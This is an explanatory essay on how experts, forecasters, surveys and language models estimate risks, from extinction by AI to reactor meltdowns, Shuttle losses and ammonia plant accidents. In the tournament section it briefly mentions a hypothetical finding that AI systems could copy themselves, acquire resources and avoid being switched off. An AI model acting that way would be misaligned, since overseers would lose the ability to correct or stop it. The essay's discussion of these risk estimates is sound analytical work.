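Intelligence analysts have traditionally expressed probabilities in words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30 per cent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

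Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, had met the same problem ten years earlier, when his colleagues all approved an official estimate that there was a "serious possibility" of the Soviet bloc attacking Yugoslavia. When he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. In 1964 he proposed a scale that tied each phrase to a range. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, "probable" about 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" 30 and "almost certainly not" 7. American agencies still use a similar scale, now with seven steps.

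Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much such scales reduce the accuracy of forecasts. They rounded 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, to the midpoint of the range each would fall in on a verbal scale. They compared the Brier scores before and after. The table gives the average increase in the score, where a higher score means more error. Superforecasters are the top 2 per cent of performers in each year of the tournaments.

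| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases, as American agencies now define them | 0.7 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Three levels (low, moderate, high) | 12 per cent | 236 per cent |
| Two levels (likely, unlikely) | 31 per cent | 562 per cent |

Some of the superforecasters' average losses are large because their original scores were close to zero on many questions, where a small added error is a large percentage increase. Their median losses were lower, at 2, 10, 55 and 142 per cent, but rounding still reduced the accuracy of the best forecasters the most.

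With seven equal ranges, the superforecasters' average loss was 86 per cent for forecasts below 14 per cent or above 86 per cent, but only 2 per cent for forecasts near even odds. The Brier score's formula explains much of this difference. If an event's true probability is p and someone reports m, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (m − p)², so an error of five percentage points raises the expected score by 1 per cent when p is 50 per cent and by 13 per cent when p is 2 per cent. The agencies' scale produces smaller losses than seven equal ranges because its lowest phrase covers only 1 to 5 per cent.

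Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, which is true for superforecasters but not for everyone. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly reduced accuracy on average but slightly improved it on the median question. Many people were too confident, and nearly a fifth of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

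The study shows that practised forecasters' probability estimates contain more information than a few phrases can express. The forecasters answered in whole percentages, on average 76 days before a question closed, so the study does not test whether they can tell one in 1,000 from one in a million. It also does not show that numerical probabilities are more informative than rankings, because rounding removes information about order too. For example, events at 1 and 12 per cent are both rounded to 7 per cent.

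### A tournament about extinction

Ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies the main obstacles as slow feedback on accuracy and the lack of good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to explore ways to address these obstacles.

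From June to October 2022, 169 people took part, including 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens, climate or existential risk in general, and 80 superforecasters. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them in writing, debated them in teams and revised them. The institute paid participants for accurate forecasts on questions that would soon have answers, and for arguments that persuaded others. For outcomes after 2030, it paid them for predicting what the other participants would say.

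According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. "Extinction" meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe. The table breaks the risk down by cause.

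| Outcome by 2100 | Experts on that cause | Superforecasters | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3 per cent | 0.38 per cent | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55 per cent | 0.074 per cent | 7 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 100 |
| Catastrophe from natural causes other than disease | 0.09 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 1.8 |

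The last row covers catastrophe from natural causes, so extinction from those causes should be even less likely than the figures shown. The groups agree most closely on this row, which also has the longest record behind it. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander found the same pattern elsewhere in the results. The groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

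Estimates also varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. The highest probability of extinction from AI given by any superforecaster was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and seven of the 163 people who answered the question gave zero.

### Do the groups agree on the ranking?

Both groups put AI first among the causes of extinction. They also nearly agree on the ratio of the probability of extinction from AI to that from nuclear war, which is 5.5 for the experts and 5.1 for the superforecasters, although the experts' probabilities are seven to eight times higher. A foundation could therefore use either group's figures to divide money between these two causes, but only the experts' median would justify an AI safeguard that breaks even at a 1 per cent probability of extinction.

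The two groups' agreement does not extend to engineered pathogens. The experts' median estimate for pathogens is about twice their median for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' median for pathogens is one-seventh of theirs for nuclear war. A foundation choosing between work on these two risks would have to decide which group to believe.

Changing the outcome or the date can also reverse the ranking. Superforecasters thought AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, but nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by then (4 per cent against 2.1 per cent). For extinction by 2030, they thought nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to be the cause. A ranking of AI against nuclear war is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the outcome and the date.

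The ranking of the risks also depends on whose estimates are used. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* examines the low end of participants' nonzero estimates for extinction. At the fifth percentile, the annual risk from nuclear war is 7.4 times the risk from AI, whereas the median is higher for AI. In the experts' column, AI specialists supplied the figure for AI and nuclear specialists the figure for nuclear war, so the column doesn't show any one person's ranking. If nuclear specialists are more cautious than AI specialists about naming high probabilities, the ratio of the AI figure to the nuclear figure will be too high.

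Participants who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear war. This is some evidence that errors cancel in a comparison. The true probability of each outcome is the same for every participant, so any difference between two people's estimates must come from their errors. If one person's estimates are higher than another's for every cause, at least part of the error is shared between causes and drops out of the ratios. But an error that every participant makes, such as overlooking the same route to extinction, does not show up in these correlations.

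### Priorities without agreed probabilities

The institute asked participants how they would allocate money and researchers' time to reduce these risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers, though they disagreed about how dangerous it is. The institute also asked them to imagine that nobody had spent anything on catastrophic risks, and to divide $50 billion among the risks. In their answers after the tournament, the superforecasters gave more to nuclear war than to AI.

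This is probably because they thought existing spending on AI risk was too low. The best use of an extra $10,000 depends on how much others already spend as well as on the probabilities. Their agreement about where to put an extra $10,000 is useful to a small donor, but they were not asked how large the whole budget should be.

### How much the agreement is worth

The two groups' agreement on the ranking is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. They read each other's arguments, and the background material on AI listed earlier estimates, four of which were 5 per cent. If participants started from those figures and adjusted them, their answers partly repeat the earlier estimates. Format greatly affected the public's estimates, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously, though people with settled views may be harder to sway.

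The sample was also unusual. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists consider AI the greatest threat to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts ranked AI first, pathogens second and nuclear war third, the same order as in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord that is widely read among effective altruists. The superforecasters also ranked AI first, so its top place is less likely to be only a result of who took part.

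Different groups of forecasters can give quite different probabilities. Alexander compared the superforecasters' 9 per cent for a catastrophe with the 30 per cent given on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, for a very similar question in the same summer.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors have equal variance, and the correlation between any two people's errors is c. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

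n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

people whose errors are independent. For 80 people and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two. Even at a correlation of 0.1, it is only nine. Recruiting more people of the same kind barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/c.

### Paying people to predict each other

Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, and a payment due in 2100 gives even forecasters who expect to be alive then little incentive now. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. The institute paid more to those who predicted these groups' forecasts most accurately. The idea is that if the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their forecasts is to work out what the evidence supports.

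In both groups, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. If this skill indicates skill at long-range forecasting, the lower figures deserve more weight. There is some evidence linking this skill to accuracy on short-range questions, but none yet for questions that take decades to resolve.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting each other's. They form a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so they may have scored higher simply because they knew what their friends think. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others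 were. Someone who assumes that other people think much as they do will score badly if their own view is unusual, whether or not it is right.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward predictions that no one believes. If everyone expects the others to stay close to a published figure of 5 per cent, predicting 5 per cent scores well. Participants gave their own forecasts separately, which reduces this problem, but those forecasts earned no reward.

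### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of debate, with prizes for persuasion, the groups disagreed about as much as before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with people weighing evidence impartially. They think it fits better with people looking for evidence that confirms their view, which is easier when no result will ever show that they were wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

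Participants gave more mundane reasons. The debate took place in written comments spread over 59 questions, and replies could take more than a week. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that many of the others suspected recent progress was hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only some of the participants.

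The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and more time, bringing together 22 people who disagreed sharply for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried half put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25 per cent, and the sceptical half put it at about 0.1 per cent. Karger said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, but hardly changed their views.

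They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. The most useful one they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. Part of the difficulty is that the sceptics thought the most alarming events very improbable. For example, they gave a 1 per cent chance that an independent evaluator would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Although the groups' starting estimates of the risk were very far apart, both would raise them if this happened, the sceptics from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

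Both groups thought that AI would probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically important work by 2100, at 88 and 90 per cent. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also surprisingly close. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a broader set of disasters that included AI killing half of humanity and leaving the survivors much worse off. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. If so, it affects how urgent precautions are more than whether anyone should take them. But forecasts for the next thousand years have even less to support them than forecasts for 2100, so their closeness may mean little.

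### Checking the forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a single person's forecast.

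Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave beforehand to each result that occurred. The first three rows cover scores that AI systems reached on standard tests, and the last covers a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21 per cent | 9 per cent |
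| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25 per cent | 7 per cent |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 44 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, experts more than superforecasters. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts had also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Perhaps the experts simply expected faster change in every field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

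The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give no reason to favour either high or low probabilities of extinction. With only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. The calculation with two imaginary forecasters also shows that an overall score is a poor measure of how well someone estimates very small probabilities.

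The errors about AI still count against the superforecasters to some extent, since a person who expects slow progress has less reason to expect an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. But correcting for this would not remove the difference between them and the experts. In a survey after the tournament, both groups estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.2 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. (These figures start lower than those in the main table because only some participants answered.) Most of the difference between the groups must therefore concern what happens after such an AI exists, which tests of mathematics and reading do not measure.

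Another group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9 per cent chance, and superforecasters a 1 per cent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that human-level AI exists.

### What AI researchers say depends on the question

The largest surveys on the subject have many more participants but require much less work from each. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed several thousand researchers who had published AI papers. One question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a severe and equally permanent loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

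Other researchers answered a version that attributed the same outcome to human inability to control future advanced AI systems. Their median was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the version that named no cause. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so the two medians together show the conjunction fallacy. A third version limited the outcome to the next 100 years, which should have lowered the answer, but the median was again 5 per cent.

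The wording of the question changed forecast dates even more. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for every occupation being fully automatable, at the same odds, was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Anyone who quotes a figure from such a survey should therefore include the question as it was asked.

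These contradictions are between groups who saw different questions, so no individual necessarily held both views. Someone who saw both versions could notice that the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, and could correct the order without knowing either probability. Respondents cannot make this correction in surveys that ask each person for only one number.

### 241 language models with one answer

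In November 2026, the psychologist Kauk put the first of those questions, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). These are AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. Kauk asked each model five times at each available setting, and each answer had to include a probability, a 90 per cent range and the most likely of four causes.

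| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Middle 90 per cent of answers | 0 to 70 per cent | 3.5 to 15.8 per cent |
| Standard deviation | 23 percentage points | 4.6 percentage points |

The models' answers were even more consistent about the cause. Loss of control over AI was the cause in 88 per cent of them, ahead of competition between developers or armies, accidents within organisations, and deliberate misuse. This is a comparative judgement, and people who agreed this closely would usually seem convincing.

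But the models learned from largely the same text, including published surveys and essays about this risk, and developers then trained them further in similar ways to give acceptable answers. About 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If the correlation between two models' errors is 0.5, all 241 models are worth about two independent assessors, about the same as the 80 superforecasters would be at that correlation. The true correlation could well be higher. The answers would be this close together whether the models were all right or had all learned the same mistake, so the narrow spread cannot show which is the case.

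The agreement also results partly from averaging. Each model's answers varied a good deal between runs, and Kauk averaged each model's five runs before comparing the models. Averaging reduces random variation but not errors that appear in every run.

The estimate rose with price, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest models to 13 per cent for the most expensive, which tend to be the most capable. Newer models also agreed more closely than older ones and gave ranges with higher upper ends. These two results might mean that the models draw on some information about their own abilities as well as on published opinion, or they might mean that some models have learned more of the literature on AI risk. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates, though it raised the upper end of their ranges.

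Kauk proposes testing whether models give the same answers when developers leave published estimates out of the training text. If new models still gave about 10 per cent, they could not have copied the figure directly. But they would still have learned from the same arguments, news reports and fiction about AI escaping human control, any of which could make loss of control the most familiar cause even if it is not the most likely.

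## Risk estimates checked against accidents: reactors, spacecraft and chemical plants

Nobody will be able to check a forecast of human extinction by 2100 for decades. But engineers estimated the chances of a commercial reactor meltdown and the loss of a Space Shuttle before either had happened, and both happened within a few years. Their estimates are a good test of the common claim that analysts can rank dangers correctly even when their probabilities are badly wrong.

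### Fault trees and event trees

Rasmussen's team calculated the probability of a core melt with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one mishap, such as a leak of cooling water, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. The smaller failures meet at an "or" gate if any one of them is enough to cause the larger failure, and at an "and" gate if all of them have to happen.

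Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of two open valves side by side in a water line. The flow stops only if both valves close, so a fault tree joins the two failures with an "and" gate.

Suppose, for illustration, that each valve is stuck shut one time in 1,000 when a plant needs emergency water. If the failures are independent, both valves are stuck one time in a million. The event tree supplies the other steps. If a leak calls for emergency water once in ten years, and operators fail to improvise another supply one time in ten, the frequency of an accident is

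0.1 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = one in 100 million per year.

Now suppose that one valve failure in ten has a cause that affects every valve in the line, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. Engineers call this a common cause failure. The chance that both valves are stuck is then

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ one in 10,000.

| | All failures independent | One failure in ten affects every valve |
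|---|---|---|
| Both of two valves stuck | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| All of three valves stuck | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accidents per year with two valves | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The common cause makes an accident a hundred times more likely, and adding a third valve barely reduces the risk. Multiplying the failure rates of backup systems without checking for shared causes of failure can therefore underestimate the risk by several orders of magnitude.

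A real reactor has perhaps billions of paths from a first mishap to a final outcome, so analysts must choose which to study. Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle to complete the trees that map these paths. Analysts can at most give good reasons to think the missing paths add little to the risk.

### What the Lewis review rejected and what it kept

Critics attacked the *Reactor Safety Study* so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The seven reviewers included past critics and defenders of the study. They could not tell whether its core-melt estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year was too high or too low, but they were certain its error bands were too narrow.

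Some of the study's choices had probably made the figure too high. The team gave no credit for people's ability to improvise, which operators had shown during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and it often chose cautious values where data were uncertain. Other choices, such as its treatment of common cause failures, had probably made the figure too low. Lewis and colleagues also found that the team had used wrong statistical methods, some of its own invention. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right even though no one could measure whether they were.

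The reviewers thought much more highly of the study's estimates of the relative probabilities of different accidents. In one type of reactor, the study found that the largest single contributor to core melts was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. The operators of the affected reactors had already dealt with it by 1978. The study also found that small leaks, human errors and "transients" (sudden disturbances to normal running) contributed a good deal to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its research and regulation enough to reflect this.

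In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The agency no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Its staff could still use the techniques to estimate the relative importance of accident sequences, provided the sequences were similar enough that poor data would not invalidate the comparison. They could also use the study's estimates to compare alternative designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

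However, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which compared reactors with hurricanes and meteors. The reviewers thought the summary made reactors look better beside other risks than the study justified. It makes sense to trust these comparisons less than comparisons between two accidents in one reactor, because the estimates being compared share far fewer sources of error.

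### Counting core melts

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency water. The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error. The study had correctly identified these categories of cause, but they are broad, so one accident is limited evidence of its accuracy.

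The absolute estimate, one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, seems less inaccurate today than it did in 1979. When the melt happened that year, American commercial plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years, and the estimate implied only about a 2 per cent chance of a melt by then. They have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years with no further melt, and the same estimate implies a 22 per cent chance of at least one in that time.

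The worldwide record depends on what one counts. The table uses rounded totals of operating experience.

| What one counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American commercial plants | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Worldwide, counting accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Worldwide, counting reactors: three melted at Fukushima | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
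| The same, with partial melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

If the true rate were one in 20,000 and melts were independent, the chance of three or more in 20,000 reactor-years would be 8 per cent, and the chance of five or more only 0.4 per cent. How well the estimate fits the record therefore depends on whether Fukushima counts once or three times. Counting it once is a fairer test of the estimate, because the melts there were not independent. One tsunami disabled the emergency power of all three reactors. Counting each reactor is better for predicting how many reactors will melt.

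People also disagree about which reactor designs to count. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. Fermi 1 was an early breeder reactor near Detroit, and the two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France were gas-cooled. Leaving these reactors out is reasonable when checking the 1975 figure, but someone in 1960 who wanted to know how dangerous nuclear power would be could not have excluded them in advance.

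Even the American record of one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with a wide range of rates, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about one in 200,000 to one in 900. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which set the Lewis review beside two earlier critiques for the power industry, argued that the 1975 figure was most likely 12 times too high and at most about four times too low. A rate 12 times lower than the 1975 figure would be one in 240,000, which gives only a 2 per cent chance of any American melt by now, while a rate four times higher would be one in 5,000, the same as the observed rate.

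Fukushima casts more doubt on the study's ranking of causes than on its estimate of total risk. The study had concluded that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. In 2011 an earthquake and the tsunami that followed it caused three of the world's five core melts. The study did not cover Japanese sites, so this does not prove its ranking wrong for American ones, but it does show that a type of event the study dismissed can cause serious accidents.

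In a later study of five American plants, the NRC also reported causes of core melt that engineers had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking coolant pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems. Analysts had found new ways to recover from an accident too. The agency advised caution about any core damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because events missing from the analysis could matter more than those included.

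### Ranking parts by importance

Analysts with a model of a plant can use importance measures to rank its parts by their contribution to the risk. One measure, named after Fussell and Vesely, is the share of the risk that would disappear if a part never failed. Another, risk achievement worth, is the factor by which the risk would increase if the part always failed.

Suppose the plant with two valves can also have an accident if a long power cut occurs and its backup generator fails. Such a power cut happens once in 2,500 years and the generator fails one time in 100, so this adds four accidents per million years to the one from valve failures, including those with a common cause.

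| Part | Share of risk that disappears if it never fails | Increase in risk if it always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 80 per cent | 80 times |
| Valves (both) | 20 per cent | 2,000 times |
| Operators' improvised supply | 20 per cent | 2.8 times |

The generator ranks first on one measure and the valves rank first on the other. An owner with money for improvements should look at the generator, while an inspector who wants to keep good equipment from deteriorating should start with the valves, because so much depends on their staying reliable.

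Both measures are ratios, so they would be the same if every accident frequency in the model were ten times too high. American guidance therefore uses them to sort equipment. A part is typically a candidate for special attention if it accounts for more than 0.5 per cent of the risk or if its failure would at least double the risk. The same calculation shows how serious an actual fault was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of a plant that discovers a broken emergency coolant pump. Analysts can set that pump's chance of failure to one and calculate how much the risk increased while it was broken.

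The NRC looks at absolute increases in risk as well as ratios, because doubling a risk may be acceptable if it is tiny but not if it is large. When a company wants to change its licence, the agency generally considers an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year very small. It will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 per year if the plant's total is below about one in 10,000, and it normally rejects anything larger. The NRC combines these figures with engineering judgement, so an applicant cannot win approval with a calculation alone.

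### The Space Shuttle

NASA abandoned such calculations after discouraging results during the Apollo programme and relied on careful design instead. "Statistics don't count for anything," its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

Engineers sorted the Shuttle's parts by the worst effect a failure could have. A National Academies review after the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 described the top category as parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. NASA could fly with such a part only by waiving its own rule, based on a written case for keeping the part. The booster joint that destroyed *Challenger* was in the top category and had a waiver. The categories ranked severity, not likelihood, so managers could not use them to tell which of many potentially fatal parts was most likely to fail.

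Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a fatal Shuttle failure was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers said about one in 100 flights and managers said about one in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

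*Challenger* broke up on the 25th Shuttle flight, and *Columbia* was lost in 2003. The Shuttle flew 135 times in all, so the observed loss rate was about one in 68.

| Chance of a loss on each flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 22 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.025 per cent | About 1 in a million |

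The record is easily long enough to rule out the managers' figure, but not to show whether the engineers should have said one in 50 or one in 150.

NASA later made retrospective estimates of the risk at each stage of the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* combined the agency's current risk model with what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights. Orr (2015) reports that it put the risk of losing crew and vehicle on the first flight at one in 12. If that is right, even the engineers' one in 100 was far too optimistic for the earliest flights. The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* were also weak evidence of safety, because even at a constant risk of one in 12, there is a 12 per cent chance of 24 successes in a row.

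The retrospective figure benefits from hindsight, since its authors knew which parts had failed. *Columbia* was lost after insulating foam from the fuel tank damaged the heat shield on its wing. NASA then gave crews ways to inspect and repair the shield in orbit, and planned rescues in case repair was not possible. Hamlin describes how the agency added these measures to its risk model. A model revised this way should give a better figure for the next flight, but it cannot show how well anyone would have judged the risk in 1981.

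### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Analysts can check whether their risk estimates agree without waiting for an accident. In an exercise that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre finished in 1987, separate teams analysed the same ammonia storage site. A later exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and also used an ammonia storage plant. That plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks.

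*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven teams' results for 11 possible accidents at a chemical site. The teams, from six European countries, visited the site and received the same documents. Six of them calculated accident frequencies.

| Accident | Lowest and highest first estimate (per year) | Highest divided by lowest | The same after teams agreed on basic facts |
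|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 1 in 670 million to 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement came from mundane choices. Some teams assessed a few metres of a pipe and others the whole length. One team assumed a pipe was in use 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. Teams also took different failure rates from the same handbook. When they repeated the calculation with agreed lengths and hours, the estimates for pipes came much closer together. Those for the unloading arms did not, and those for the truck's tank moved further apart.

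An analyst's own error range is a poor guide to how much other analysts' estimates will differ. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which the ranges that teams gave were much narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates. Lewis and colleagues had already criticized the error ranges in the *Reactor Safety Study* as too narrow.

Lauridsen and colleagues found "good consensus on the ranking" among the six teams, which is true at the top of the list. Four teams initially ranked the ship's unloading arm as the most likely to fail, and all six did after the recalculation, although their estimates of its failure frequency still ranged from one in 77,000 to one in 125 per year. A plant manager could safely have used the ranking to decide to inspect that arm first.

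Agreement was weaker lower in the ranking. The figures do not quite support Lauridsen and colleagues' report that all the teams considered the bursting of a truck's tank the least likely accident. One team's first estimates made the 10-inch pipe even less likely to break, and in the recalculation another team put the truck's tank fourth out of 11. All six teams gave recalculated frequencies for eight of the accidents, which form 28 pairs. They agreed unanimously on the order of only nine pairs, seven of which included the ship's arm. That is still many more than the roughly one unanimous pair expected by chance.

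One team ranked failure of the truck's unloading arm second, and another ranked it eighth out of ten. The first team considered four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves by accident, a defective flange and a badly made connection. It had data only for the broken arm, and its guesses for the other three dominated the result. Lauridsen and colleagues treat this estimate as an outlier. The team may have been too pessimistic, or it may have been the only one to give enough weight to trucks that drive off with the hose attached.

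The seventh team ranked the accidents without using frequencies, by counting the barriers that would have to fail before each one could happen. It ranked the truck-tank accident among the most likely and the ship-arm accident among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the other teams' order. Counting barriers doesn't account for how strong each one is. The rankings that agreed all came from numerical estimates, so their agreement isn't evidence that analysts do better without numbers. The six teams also shared some of their data, which would make them agree even where the data were wrong.

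Planners needed absolute risk figures as well as a ranking. Dutch rules for existing plants limit the chance that someone living at a given spot is killed to one in 100,000 per year. Five teams' figures can be compared for how far from the plant the risk exceeds this limit. Their average distances ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, so a house 500 metres away could be inside or outside the danger zone depending on who did the analysis. But rough figures were enough to judge the risk to the population as a whole, which the organisers had deliberately raised by inventing a denser town. Every team that calculated this risk put it far above the Dutch limit and found the plant unacceptable.

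### How omissions affect a ranking

This record supports a limited version of the claim that rankings are more reliable than absolute figures. Analysts who model one system can usually identify its dominant hazard if it is much more likely than the others, but there is little evidence that they rank the lesser hazards accurately. The ammonia teams compared their rankings only with each other, whereas the total risk estimates for reactors and the Shuttle could be checked against a few accidents.

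Omitting a type of failure can make both numerical probabilities and comparative judgements wrong. Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that reactor risk assessments assume that pressure vessels never fail, although the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts shut down because its vessel had become brittle. It adds that the assessments assume that plants always follow safety rules and have no design faults, although plants report more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems a year. Leaving these out makes the total risk estimate too low. A ranking made from the same model also omits the vessel, however dangerous it is, and comparing the listed parts with each other cannot reveal the omission.

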